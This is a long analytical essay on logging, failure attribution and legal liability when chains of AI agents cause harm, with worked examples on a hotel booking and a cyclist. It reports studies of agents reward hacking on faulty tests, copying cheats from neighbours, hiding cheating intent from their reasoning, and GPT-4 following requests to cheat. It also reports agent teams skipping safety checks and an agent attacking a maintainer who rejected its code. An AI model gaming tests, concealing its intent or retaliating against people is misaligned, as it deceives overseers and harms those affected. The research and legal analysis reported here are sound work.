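| Actor | The running copy, its model version and its settings |
| Tool call | The exact request to the hotel, with dates, rooms and price |
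| Result | The hotel's reply, confirming a non-refundable booking |
| Time | When each of these happened |
| Common reference | One number for the whole job, which all three companies attach to their entries |

Without the common reference, someone would have to match three companies' logs by comparing times and amounts. Each entry should also cite the message it responds to, because two companies' clocks may differ by more than the few seconds between an instruction and a booking. Bucci and Lu want chains to be traceable across organisations as a design requirement, because each organisation keeps its own records and it may be impossible to join them later.

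Many logs store only what an agent produced, not the instructions it received. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 184 failed runs with logs of this kind and concluded that in at least 21% of them, a developer couldn't reliably work out which agent was at fault. The hotel would be in a similar position, because it sees the sub-agent's request but not the message that prompted it.

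### Signed logs and who keeps them

A digital signature on each entry shows who made it and whether anyone has altered it, but not whether the signer has since deleted other entries. A hash chain makes deletions detectable. Each entry gets a hash, the same kind of short code that can identify a model's file, which a function *H* computes from the entry and the previous code:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, entry n)

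If the vendor alters or removes entry 3, every later code changes too. The vendor could recalculate them all, so somebody else needs a copy of a recent code. For example, the vendor's software could send the hotel its latest code with each booking. If the vendor later changed any entry made before that booking, its log would no longer match the hotel's copy.

None of this guarantees that an entry is true. If the vendor's software recorded that it had passed on a limit when it hadn't, the chain would preserve the false entry. Bucci and Lu point out that a record's value as evidence also depends on how an organisation creates it, protects it, and makes it available.

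Operators usually keep their own agents' logs, so the best evidence against the vendor would be on the vendor's servers. The NYPD also controlled evidence against itself when it supplied a mostly illegible roster for the protest outside the Brooklyn station house. A simple improvement is for both sides of each handover to keep a copy of the record. If the vendor's agent signed a receipt for the planner's instructions, including the $4,000 limit, the vendor couldn't later claim that the limit never arrived. But the receipt wouldn't cover the handover inside the vendor's own systems, from its agent to the payment sub-agent. To check that handover, the company would need the vendor's cooperation or an independent service that had stored the vendor's logs.

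### How gaps multiply

Suppose a chain has *n* steps, each run by a different company, and each company keeps its record with probability *q*, independently of the others. The probability that every record survives is qⁿ. With q = 0.9 and four steps,

0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66,

so about a third of chains would have a gap. Over ten steps the probability falls to 0.35. To have a 95% chance of rebuilding a four-step chain, each company would need to keep its record almost 99% of the time.

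The conference booking has four steps (the planner, the vendor's agent, the payment sub-agent and the hotel) but involves only three companies. If the vendor keeps both of its agents' records in one system, those records will probably survive or disappear together, and the probability that all the records survive rises to 0.9³, or 0.73. If all three companies used the same logging service, and it either kept everything or lost everything, the probability would be 0.9.

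Independence can also fail in a way that makes a full record less likely. The software crash that caused the overspend might have stopped the logging too, or the vendor might delete an embarrassing record. If the vendor's reliability fell to 0.5 in disputed cases, the probability of a full record would be 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9, or about 0.41. A company's ordinary record-keeping is therefore a poor guide to what records an injured person will find.

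Keeping second copies of the records helps a great deal. If another party independently kept a copy of each step's record, also with 0.9 reliability, the chance of losing the record of any given step would fall from 10% to 1%, and the records of all four steps would survive 96% of the time.

### From who acted to what went wrong

A complete record should show which agent made the booking, but finding the cause of the overspend is a separate, harder task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that weak analysis can turn a complete log into "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation".

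Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, tested whether AI models could do this analysis. They collected 184 failures from 127 systems of cooperating agents that were trying to answer questions requiring web searches, files and calculations. Chen and colleagues later re-examined these runs. For each failure, three experts labelled the agent responsible and the "decisive error", the earliest mistake that, if corrected, would have turned the failure into a success. The labelling took about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per failure.

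Zhang and colleagues then tested three ways for a language model to find the mistake in the logs of this dataset, called Who&When. The model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was best for naming the agent, with 53.5% accuracy. Going step by step was best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for random guessing.

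Results have improved since then. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) appears to report the highest scores on the whole of Who&When. Its method maps how each step uses earlier ones, then traces the error along those links. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on the dataset's longer runs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82.1% of the time and the right step 35.7% of the time, though these percentages suggest a test of only 28 runs.

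Tracing a failure to its cause remains difficult when the record is long. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) tested their method on 1,140 failures that averaged 156 steps each, and it found the exact step that caused the failure in fewer than a quarter of them.

| Failures analysed | Source | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, in 2025 | Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% |
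| Who&When, in 2026 | Deng and colleagues | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Long runs | Luo and colleagues | 52.3% | 23.6% |
| Failures with full records and replay | Chen and colleagues | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Sample with planted errors | Deng and colleagues | 85.4% | 80.3% |

The last row comes from Who&When Pro, a newer dataset. According to *ReCast* (2026), it contains 12,326 failed runs. Its makers created each by planting a single error in a successful run, and kept only the runs that then failed. This makes it possible to know reliably which step caused each failure, but the scores don't carry over to natural failures. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) identified the right step in 90.9% of planted failures but only 27.1% of natural ones. The difference is partly due to length, since the planted failures had about 6 candidate steps each and the natural ones about 27.

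More complete records also make it easier to find the step that caused the failure. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the system description from the logs, accuracy fell from 30% to 17%.

An investigator can use these methods to decide where to look first, but they aren't reliable enough to settle a dispute about one booking. Zhang and colleagues found that even their weak methods could identify which agent in a system failed most often across many runs. That would help the vendor decide which software to repair, but it wouldn't help the hotel much in the dispute over its $6,500.

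### Replaying the failure

Most of these methods rely only on reading the log. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that reading a log can't distinguish a cause from something that merely happened in the same run. They propose restoring the system to a point before the failure, changing one thing and letting it continue. In the conference booking, an investigator could put the $4,000 limit back into the message and see whether the payment sub-agent still spent $6,500.

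Restoring a system exactly is difficult. In a simulated environment where tools sometimes failed at random, Pakhomov and Nijkamp made copies that passed a check for being identical to the original. The copies still behaved differently from the original run in 9 of 24 cases at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher rate. They did not include the position of the random-number generator, and saving it fixed the problem. The test did not involve an AI model, which would add its own randomness. Replaying the booking would also require the hotel's prices and availability from that day and the same version of each model.

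Some companies already use replay in their own systems. *CARE* (2026), which describes a customer-service system, varies the model, the instructions and the tools separately where it can. If it can't isolate a cause, it labels the failure "multi-cause or unknown". This label would also be useful in disputes, because an investigator who has to name one agent will sometimes name the wrong one.

### When every agent keeps to its own task

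Sometimes harm results even though no step was obviously wrong. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to write software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software had to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. In some runs, a single agent did the job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight coding agents running on the same model.

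With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the team's software caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only about 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender meant to avoid misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's behavior alone or in one kind of team does not reliably predict its behavior in another kind of team.

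Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who don't help because others could. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished software on patient data, notice that it missed sepsis cases, or try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap, but this isn't proof that they caused it, because the researchers observed the behaviours rather than assigning them. On the recommender task, the same behaviours accounted for only 16% of the gap, which could have been chance.

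Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's code, raised the share of sepsis cases caught by an average of 26 percentage points. Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help. The lead alone made little difference on the recommender task (1.5 points, not statistically significant), but combining a lead with a written safety specification helped on both tasks. All the models were Anthropic's, so other companies' models may respond differently.

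Such a team's log would show eight agents doing what the manager had asked. The failure was a missed check, which a log can reveal only if it also records whose job the check was. Appointing a safety lead creates that record. Minneapolis similarly puts the officers it lends under a named senior officer from their own force.

### When the agent learned it from another

The agent that breaks a rule may also have picked up the idea from another agent. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail, and told them not to write code just to pass that test. Among agents that could see a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

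In networks of 256 agents, Vaid planted one cheater and let each agent see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating still spread when an AI reviewer rejected it. The reviewer turned down 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat.

An operator's wording can also prompt agents to cheat. When agents working alone read a sentence saying that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. An investigator who looked only at the agents would miss this cause.

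If the payment sub-agent broke its limit because it had seen another agent's overspend go through, its own actions would show only the last step in what caused the harm, so the investigator would also need to know what it had read. Searching for copied text might not help, because in one of Vaid's experiments every agent that cheated wrote its own code. Influence from other agents doesn't fully excuse the one that acted last, since Claude Opus 5.5 saw the same cheats accepted and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

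### When several agents contributed

Suppose the planner wrote "around $4,000", the vendor's agent passed this on as "flexible budget", and the payment sub-agent booked $6,500 without asking. Correcting any one of these acts would have prevented the overspend, so all three meet the definition of a decisive error.

Zhang and colleagues break such ties by choosing the earliest error, so they would blame the planner. Chen and colleagues would instead blame a later agent if it was supposed to catch the mistake and didn't. From the same record, they would therefore blame the payment sub-agent if its job included querying unclear budgets. Both rules are reasonable ways to decide what to repair first, but neither was designed to decide who should pay for the harm.

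The opposite case is harder to detect. Suppose the vendor's agent left out the limit, and the payment sub-agent also had a fault that made it ignore limits. Restoring the limit alone wouldn't have prevented the overspend, because the sub-agent would have ignored it, and repairing the sub-agent alone wouldn't have prevented it either, because no limit had arrived. An investigator who replayed the events and changed one thing at a time would therefore wrongly clear both agents.

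The investigator has to change both together. With *n* suspected mistakes, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to try, which is 3 for two mistakes and 1,023 for ten. In practice, someone has to decide which combinations are plausible enough to test.

Experts also disagree about causes. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three specialists independently marked the mistakes in 289 logs and differed on the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. Some disagreements arose because the specialists had different ideas of how the agents should have approached the task, such as whether to search the web first or write code. The paper argues that several answers can be valid at once, and that datasets with a single right answer make AI models look worse at identifying failures than they are. If this is right, an investigator's report should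 list every contributing act and the strength of the evidence for each.

### Can the agent explain what it did?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and an operator can save that text. It is useful evidence of what information an agent had. If the payment sub-agent's reasoning mentioned a $4,000 limit, the vendor would struggle to argue that the limit never reached the sub-agent.

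An agent's written reasoning is weaker evidence of why it acted. Agents in Vaid's experiments often wrote that they were copying a cheat because the system had accepted it, but Vaid doesn't rely on these statements, since written reasoning can omit the real causes. Vaid tested the explanation by adding a line to the record saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Copying fell from 96% to 68%, so acceptance mattered but can't have been the only cause. Vaid also cites earlier research in which developers penalised agents in training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. The agents kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in their reasoning.

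An explanation that someone requests weeks later is even less useful. The copy that made the booking may no longer exist, so the vendor would probably give the log to a new copy and ask what happened. That copy would have the same evidence as any outside model reading the log, and similar accuracy. A model's answer may also leave out information it has picked up from the log. Zheng and colleagues found that one small model named the right step in at most 14% of shorter runs, while a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity found it in 48%.

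It is therefore best to treat an agent's account as a lead to check. Investigators in New York likewise checked the account of the sergeant who denied being the man in the video by comparing it with the footage.

### What logging costs and what it reveals

Logs of agents' runs cost little to store. A long run of about 150 steps comes to roughly 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 200 kilobytes of text. At a typical cloud price of two cents per gigabyte per month, storing a million such runs would cost about $4 a month. Recording each agent's full input at every step might make the logs a hundred times larger, which would raise the cost to about $400 a month.

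Analysing the logs takes more computation, but how much depends greatly on the method. On the long runs that Luo and colleagues tested, their method used about 22,000 tokens per failure, while going through the log step by step used up to 950,000 and was less accurate. An operator would need to analyse the logs only when something had gone wrong.

Privacy is a stronger objection. The common reference that lets an investigator join three companies' logs would let the companies join them for other purposes too, including the kind of tracking that worries Flanagan. The vendor may also want to keep business secrets from the hotel, such as what it offered to pay elsewhere.

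The companies could prevent tampering without pooling their logs. Each could keep its log private, give the others only the hash codes, and disclose the relevant entries if a dispute arose. They would need to add random text to each entry before hashing it, because otherwise the hotel could find a budget by hashing every likely amount until one matched. A new reference number for each job would also make it harder to connect one customer's bookings over time.

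Operators could store less by deleting the many runs in which the agent only compared prices. If a run ended in a payment, a deletion or a message to someone outside, it would be better to keep the whole run than to delete the browsing that came before, because Vaid's results suggest that the explanation for a bad payment may lie in something the agent read earlier.

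## Who pays when a sub-agent causes harm?

Even if an investigator can show which agent overspent, a firm has to pay. In the conference booking, the travel vendor will usually pay in the end, although the hotel may first collect from the conference company. A stranger who never dealt with any of these firms will find it harder to collect.

Suppose the company accepts that it owes the $4,000 it budgeted for hotels, and everyone is arguing about the other $2,500.

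### In law, a subagent is a person or a firm

Lawyers use "subagent" differently from the way engineers use "sub-agent". Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006) defines a subagent as a person whom an agent appoints to do work that the agent had agreed to do for its principal. The subagent acts for both the principal and the appointing agent, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for what the subagent does.

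The payment sub-agent can't be a subagent in the legal sense, because it isn't a person. The conference booking involves only one legal grant of authority, from the company to the vendor. In all exchanges between the vendor's agent and the payment sub-agent, the vendor is using software to do its own job.

Suppose the vendor had instead hired PayCo, a separate firm with its own payment agent. PayCo would be a subagent, and the vendor would be responsible to the company for PayCo's overspend.

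An agent also needs authority to appoint a subagent. Kolt explains that it typically has this authority when it reasonably believes the principal consents, or in an emergency when it can't reach the principal and must act to protect the principal's interests. AI agents may pass work to outside services many times an hour, so a company that cares who handles its money should specify in its contract with the vendor when the agent may appoint subagents.

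The vendor may be a supplier rather than an agent. For example, a travel firm that buys hotel rooms and resells them at its own price is a supplier, and the hotel's contract is with that firm alone. According to the Restatement's commentary, which Kolt quotes, such roles are often ambiguous and can change between stages of a deal.

### Who bears the $2,500?

The hotel would start with contract law. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every US state except New York has adopted, addresses the objection that no human agreed to the price. *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) quotes Connecticut's version, under which electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. But that rule doesn't determine who is bound when the program's operator was acting for someone else, so the hotel still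 needs agency law.

The company had limited the vendor to $4,000, so the vendor had no actual authority to commit $6,500. The hotel's rights then depend on what it knew:

- If the company had told the hotel to accept the vendor's bookings, the vendor had apparent authority, and the hotel can collect the full price from the company. The company can then claim $2,500 from the vendor, because an agent has a duty to stay within its actual authority.
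- If the vendor named the company but the company had never dealt with the hotel, there was probably no apparent authority. However, someone who claims to act for another impliedly promises that they have authority to do so. The vendor broke that promise and owes the hotel its loss.
- If the vendor didn't reveal that it was acting for anyone, the vendor is a party to the contract and must pay. The hotel may also be able to pursue the company. An undisclosed principal can't rely on a private limit if the hotel, had it known about the principal, would reasonably have assumed that the agent had wider authority.

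The vendor ultimately pays the $2,500 in all three cases, if it can. The result changes if the company's own planner caused the confusion. The planner is the company's software, so its messages count as the company's. If it mistakenly wrote "up to $7,000" and the vendor reasonably relied on that, the vendor had actual authority and the company pays the excess.

The company is unlikely to be vicariously liable for the vendor. It would be liable as it is for an employee only if it had the right to control how the vendor did its work, and a travel firm's customers rarely have that right.

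Negligence and product liability claims usually fail because US courts generally leave purely financial losses to contract law. Careless false statements are one exception. If the payment sub-agent sent the hotel a false confirmation that the company had approved the price, the hotel might have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, but that claim too would be against the vendor.

An indemnity is one firm's promise to cover another's losses. It doesn't reduce the hotel's rights, but it can later move the loss from one firm to another. If the payment software was faulty, the vendor will want its developer to repay the $2,500. Software contracts often cap such claims at a year's fees. With a subscription of $100 a month, the developer would pay at most $1,200 and the vendor would bear at least $1,300.

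| Route | Whom the hotel can pursue | Who ends up with the $2,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, with apparent authority | The company | The vendor, if the company recovers the money |
| Contract, without apparent authority | The vendor, and perhaps an undisclosed company | The vendor |
| Vicarious liability | Normally nobody new | The vendor, under contract |
| Negligence or product liability | Usually nobody, except over a false statement | The vendor, under contract |
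| Indemnity | Nobody new | The developer up to the cap, then the vendor |

Firms sometimes absorb such losses without a dispute. Desai and Riedl cite a *New York Times* report about a company whose AI software quoted customers the wrong prices, which the chief executive honoured.

### When the victim is a stranger

Suppose the payment sub-agent also books a coach to bring guests from the airport. It picks the cheapest operator, whose safety inspection has expired. The brakes fail and the coach hits a cyclist, whose losses come to $300,000. She has no contract with anyone involved, and the coach operator is bankrupt and uninsured.

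If a human clerk at the vendor had carelessly made that booking, the vendor would be vicariously liable, even if it had trained the clerk well. Software isn't an employee, so the cyclist would probably have to show that the vendor itself was careless. Under the Restatement, a principal is liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for firms that design, deploy or supervise AI agents. But the vendor could reply that it had bought well-reviewed software, tested it and checked a sample of its bookings. If a jury accepted that, the cyclist would lose, though she could have won if a clerk had made the same mistake.

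Under section 1983, American cities are not liable for harm merely because an employee caused it, so the Denver protesters had to prove a failure by the city itself. Without a rule making private firms liable for their software's mistakes, they would get similar protection whenever they replaced a clerk with an AI agent.

The cyclist could also sue the developer for defective design. US courts are still deciding when software counts as a product, though in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot go ahead.

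The developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular sequence of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that excusing developers because the exact path to the harm was novel or obscure misplaces responsibility. That seems right here, since anyone could foresee that booking software might choose an unsafe coach.

California's AB 316, which bars defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy for harm, could apply to the conference company as well as the vendor and the developer. The law doesn't by itself make any of them liable, so the cyclist must still prove negligence or another ground for her claim.

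AB 316 lets defendants present evidence about the fault of "any other person or entity". Software is neither a person nor an entity, so if a jury divides the fault, it should assign all of it to people and organisations and none to the payment sub-agent.

### Should courts judge software like a human agent?

Legal writers disagree about how to close the gap between the clerk and the software. The traditional view treats the software as a tool. Desai and Riedl oppose applying agency law directly to software. They would instead use that law as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, such as agents that exceed their authority.

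This approach always leads back to a person or firm, but the cyclist has to prove that the firm was careless. It may also not be permanent. Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that the Restatement's commentary classifies programs as instrumentalities of their users only "at present". Powell argues for recognising autonomous systems as legal persons.

Another approach treats the firms as the agents. That suits chains with several companies, since section 3.15 would apply to PayCo just as it would to a human subcontractor. But it doesn't help with a mistake made entirely inside one firm, such as the coach booking.

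Ayres and Balkin address this problem more directly, arguing that people shouldn't be able to lower their duty of care by using an AI agent in place of a human one. In the cyclist's case, a court could ask whether a reasonably careful clerk would have checked the inspection and, if so, hold the vendor liable.

Ayres and Balkin also want the law to presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, which matters for claims that require intent. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) similarly propose treating an AI system's conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes without giving the system legal status.

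Kolt warns that if agency law is applied naively, an operator might reduce its liability by supervising its software less, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs often depends on how much control the principal has. Kolt suggests looking instead at which firms could have prevented the harm and which have the resources to pay for it.

It is a weak objection that a human standard is harsh on software that makes fewer but stranger mistakes than people, because employers also pay for the rare mistakes of excellent clerks. If software made two unsafe choices in 10,000 coach bookings and clerks made twenty, the vendor could still lose both lawsuits over the software's choices, but it would face two claims instead of twenty.

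*AI agent agency* raises the separate concern that calling software an agent may lead consumers to assume it owes them loyalty. Courts can avoid this by borrowing the standard of care without calling the software an agent.

### The Air Canada and Workday cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told a customer that he could buy a ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. It awarded about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

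The case is useful to the hotel because the customer's loss was purely financial. But it is weak authority because the tribunal handles small claims, its decisions don't bind courts, and only one company was involved.

*Mobley v. Workday* is closer to a delegation chain. Derek Mobley says that he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and that they rejected him every time. He sued Workday, not the employers, for discrimination based on race, age and disability.

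In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in northern California dismissed the claim that Workday was an employment agency but let the plaintiff, Mobley, argue that it was the employers' agent, according to Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024). Akin's *Court allows discrimination claims against AI hiring tool to proceed* says Lin found it plausible that employers had delegated their usual job of rejecting and advancing candidates to Workday. The possible agent was therefore Workday itself, and the degree of automation strengthened the claim against it.

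In May 2025 the court preliminarily allowed the case to proceed as a nationwide collective action on age discrimination. Smith Gambrell Russell's *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire* reports that the group could include millions of applicants and that the court ordered Workday to hand over its customer list. Workday then argued, HR Dive reports, that the federal age discrimination law doesn't protect job applicants from practices that unintentionally disadvantage older people. Lin refused to dismiss the claims on that ground in March 2026. *The Workday AI litigation moves forward* (Fellows, 2026) reported on 2 July that Lin had also largely rejected Workday's latest attempt to dismiss amended claims.

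These rulings don't establish that Workday discriminated against anyone. They also depend on unusual wording. The federal statutes cited in *Algorithm as Agent* (Chang, 2026) define an employer to include its agents, so an applicant can sue the firm in the middle directly. The cyclist has no such statute. Smith Gambrell Russell expects the case to raise the risk of indemnity disputes between vendors and employers. Such disputes would resemble the one between the vendor and its developer.

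### Europe's new product liability rules

Most of this debate relies on common law, as *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) points out, but the European Union has legislated. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. It covers products that firms place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

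The hotel couldn't use the new directive to recover the $2,500, because only natural persons can claim and the directive doesn't cover purely financial loss. It would cover the cyclist's injuries. It would also cover a private person's files if an AI agent destroyed them, but not files used for work.

If the accident happened in Europe, the cyclist could sue the developer of the payment software and perhaps the company that supplied its AI model. She couldn't use the directive against the vendor merely for running the software, though the vendor could count as a manufacturer if it had substantially modified the software and then supplied it to others. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on fault-based claims, so claims against operators still depend mainly on national law.

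The cyclist would normally have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them. Once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence. Chambers' *Defective by design* lists three situations in which a court must presume a defect, unless the defendant proves otherwise:

- the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence;
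- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm;
- the product obviously malfunctioned during normal use.

A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. This could help a claimant whose only evidence is a long log that experts interpret differently.

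However, the disclosure rule covers only evidence the defendant has, so a developer that never kept logs has none to hand over. The rule would work better alongside a duty to keep records.

### Do people escape blame by delegating?

The law usually tries to stop principals from escaping responsibility by using someone else. Experiments suggest that ordinary people are more forgiving.

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, put students in Zurich into groups of four. Player A could give everyone 5 points, or give A and B 9 each and the other two players 1 each. Player A could also leave the choice to B. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to 7 points from the rest of the group. In a separate version, A could delegate to a die that chose the unfair split 40% of the time.

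| Who made the unfair choice | Points taken from A | Points taken from B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| B, after A delegated | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| A, in the version with a die | 4.64 | 0.35 |
| The die, after A delegated | 2.98 | 0.68 |

A avoided most of the punishment by delegating to B, although A gained just as much from the unfair split. Total punishment hardly changed, so it had shifted to B. When the die chose, total punishment fell by about a quarter, from 4.99 to 3.66 points, because a die, like an AI agent, cannot be punished.

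People also delegated strategically. Player A delegated 56% of the time when the others could punish, compared with 17% when they couldn't. The stakes were small, and the participants were judging blame rather than legal liability.

Using an intermediary doesn't always reduce the decision maker's punishment. In *Shifting blame*, Garofalo and Rott tested a version in which the decision maker kept the decision but could have a spokesperson announce it. Recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily when the spokesperson delivered the bad news.

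*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines whether delegating changes what people ask for. In one of its 13 experiments, 597 people could earn more by overstating the results of ten die rolls. When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. This fell to about 75% when they gave a machine explicit rules, about half when they chose its training data, and about 15% when they only set a dial between accuracy and profit.

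Machines also complied with requests to cheat more often than humans did. In the die-roll task, GPT-4 followed 93% of requests to cheat fully, compared with 42% for human agents, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In a task about evading tax, the figures were 61% and 26%. These are old models, and newer ones may refuse more often. When people wrote die-roll instructions in ordinary language, Köbis and colleagues found no evidence that they asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans.

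The dial result matters most for liability. If principals had to pay only for harm they explicitly requested, they would have a reason to set vague goals and leave the method to the software. A company that tells its planner to "get the best deal, whatever it takes" shouldn't be better off than one that gives careful instructions.

### Four ways to divide the loss

A legislature could choose a simpler rule than the current mix of contract and tort law. The table applies four possible rules to the hotel's $2,500. Under the insurance rule in the table, every operator would have to be insured.

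| Rule | If every firm can pay | If the vendor is bankrupt | If nobody can trace the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| First principal pays | The company | The company | The hotel bears the loss |
| Last operator pays | The vendor | The hotel bears the loss | The vendor |
| Joint liability | Either firm, then they share the cost | The company | The vendor |
| Compulsory insurance | The vendor's insurer | The vendor's insurer | The vendor's insurer |

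Making the first principal pay resembles Colorado's rule that the police force requesting help is responsible for visiting officers. When the first principal is a company, this gives it a reason to choose vendors carefully. But the first principal may be a person who typed two sentences asking an app to arrange a holiday. That person can't inspect the vendor's software and probably can't pay an injured cyclist $300,000.

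A rule that the last operator pays is closer to the King County agreement, which leaves each police force liable for its own officers. The vendor is usually better placed to prevent harm because it can test its software, limit it and switch it off.

The weakness is that a firm could put its riskiest agent in a separate company with almost no money. Powell discusses proposals to go further by using US company law to put software in control of a company with no human members. States could amend their laws to prevent this, but an ordinary shell company would work nearly as well.

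Joint liability lets the victim collect the whole sum from any responsible firm, which can then seek contributions from the others. Suppose there are three such firms, and for each there is independently an 80% chance that the victim can find it and that it can pay. A rule that picks one firm compensates the victim 80% of the time. With joint liability the probability is

1 − 0.2³ = 0.992,

or about 99%. Rebuilding a complete record requires evidence from every link, but joint liability needs only one solvent firm. The advantage shrinks if one owner controls all three firms, because they may fail together.

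The drawback of joint liability is that a firm can pay far more than its share. Suppose a jury awards the cyclist $300,000 for her injuries and assigns 50% of the fault to the coach operator, 30% to the vendor, and 10% each to the developer and the conference company. If each firm pays only its own share and the coach operator is bankrupt, the cyclist gets $150,000. Under joint liability she gets the full $300,000. If the remaining firms split the coach operator's half in proportion to their fault, the vendor pays $180,000 in total and the other two pay $60,000 each. If the vendor goes bankrupt too, the developer and the conference company pay $150,000 each, five times their original shares.

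California compromises by applying joint liability to economic losses such as medical bills, while each defendant pays only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. The EU directive applies joint liability whenever it makes more than one firm liable for the same damage. It also lets member states set up schemes to compensate victims when those firms are insolvent.

Joint liability seems the fairest rule for strangers such as the cyclist, who had no way to choose or check the firms involved. The hotel needs less protection, because it can ask for payment in advance or refuse an agent that can't prove its authority. A rule that the last operator pays may be enough for business customers like the hotel.

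The firms would still have to divide the cost among themselves, and could end up in a long dispute like the one between Denver and Aurora. They could avoid some of this by agreeing on a formula in advance.

Bartling and Fischbacher offer one possible formula. They measure each person's responsibility by how much that person's action raised the probability of the bad outcome. If p₀ is the probability at the start, and an action raises it from p to p′, the share is

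(p′ − p) / (1 − p₀),

provided that every action raised the probability.

Suppose the chance of an overspend was 2% at first. It rose to 10% when the planner wrote "around $4,000", to 50% when the vendor's agent changed this to "flexible budget", and to 100% when the payment sub-agent made the booking. The company's planner added 8 of the 98 percentage points, so the company pays 8/98 of the $2,500, or about $204. The vendor ran the other two agents, so it pays the remaining $2,296. Investigators could estimate these probabilities by replaying the booking many times from each point, though the firms would probably dispute the results.

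This measure assigns no responsibility to chance, so someone who makes a decision by rolling a die is responsible for the result. Applied to software, that principle is consistent with California's refusal to accept autonomy as a defence.

Insurance can pay the victim before the firms settle who is liable. Compulsory cover for operators would also protect victims when a vendor goes bankrupt, as compulsory motor insurance does when a driver can't pay. But insurers may be reluctant to cover risks they can't yet price. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A legislature could begin by requiring cover for agents that spend large sums or arrange physical services, since an agent that only compares prices is unlikely to injure anyone.

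Some operators would ignore the requirement. Many countries have funds that compensate victims of uninsured and hit-and-run drivers, and insurers could finance a similar fund for AI agents. It could pay the cyclist even if nobody found the operator, but she would first have to show that an AI agent had made the booking.

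## Who can force an unidentified agent's operator to answer?

Rules for dividing a loss help only if the victim can find someone to share it. In two prominent cases in 2026, an AI agent harmed a stranger and outsiders could not tell who was running it. Both operators eventually came forward, one anonymously.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts. The library is downloaded about 130 million times a month, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki of his first written account of the incident. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun on GitHub, a website where many open-source projects keep their code, proposed a small change to make matplotlib faster. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (Willison, 2026) describes the proposal as clearly AI-generated. Shambaugh rejected it, and the account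 replied with a link to an article on its blog that accused him of prejudice.

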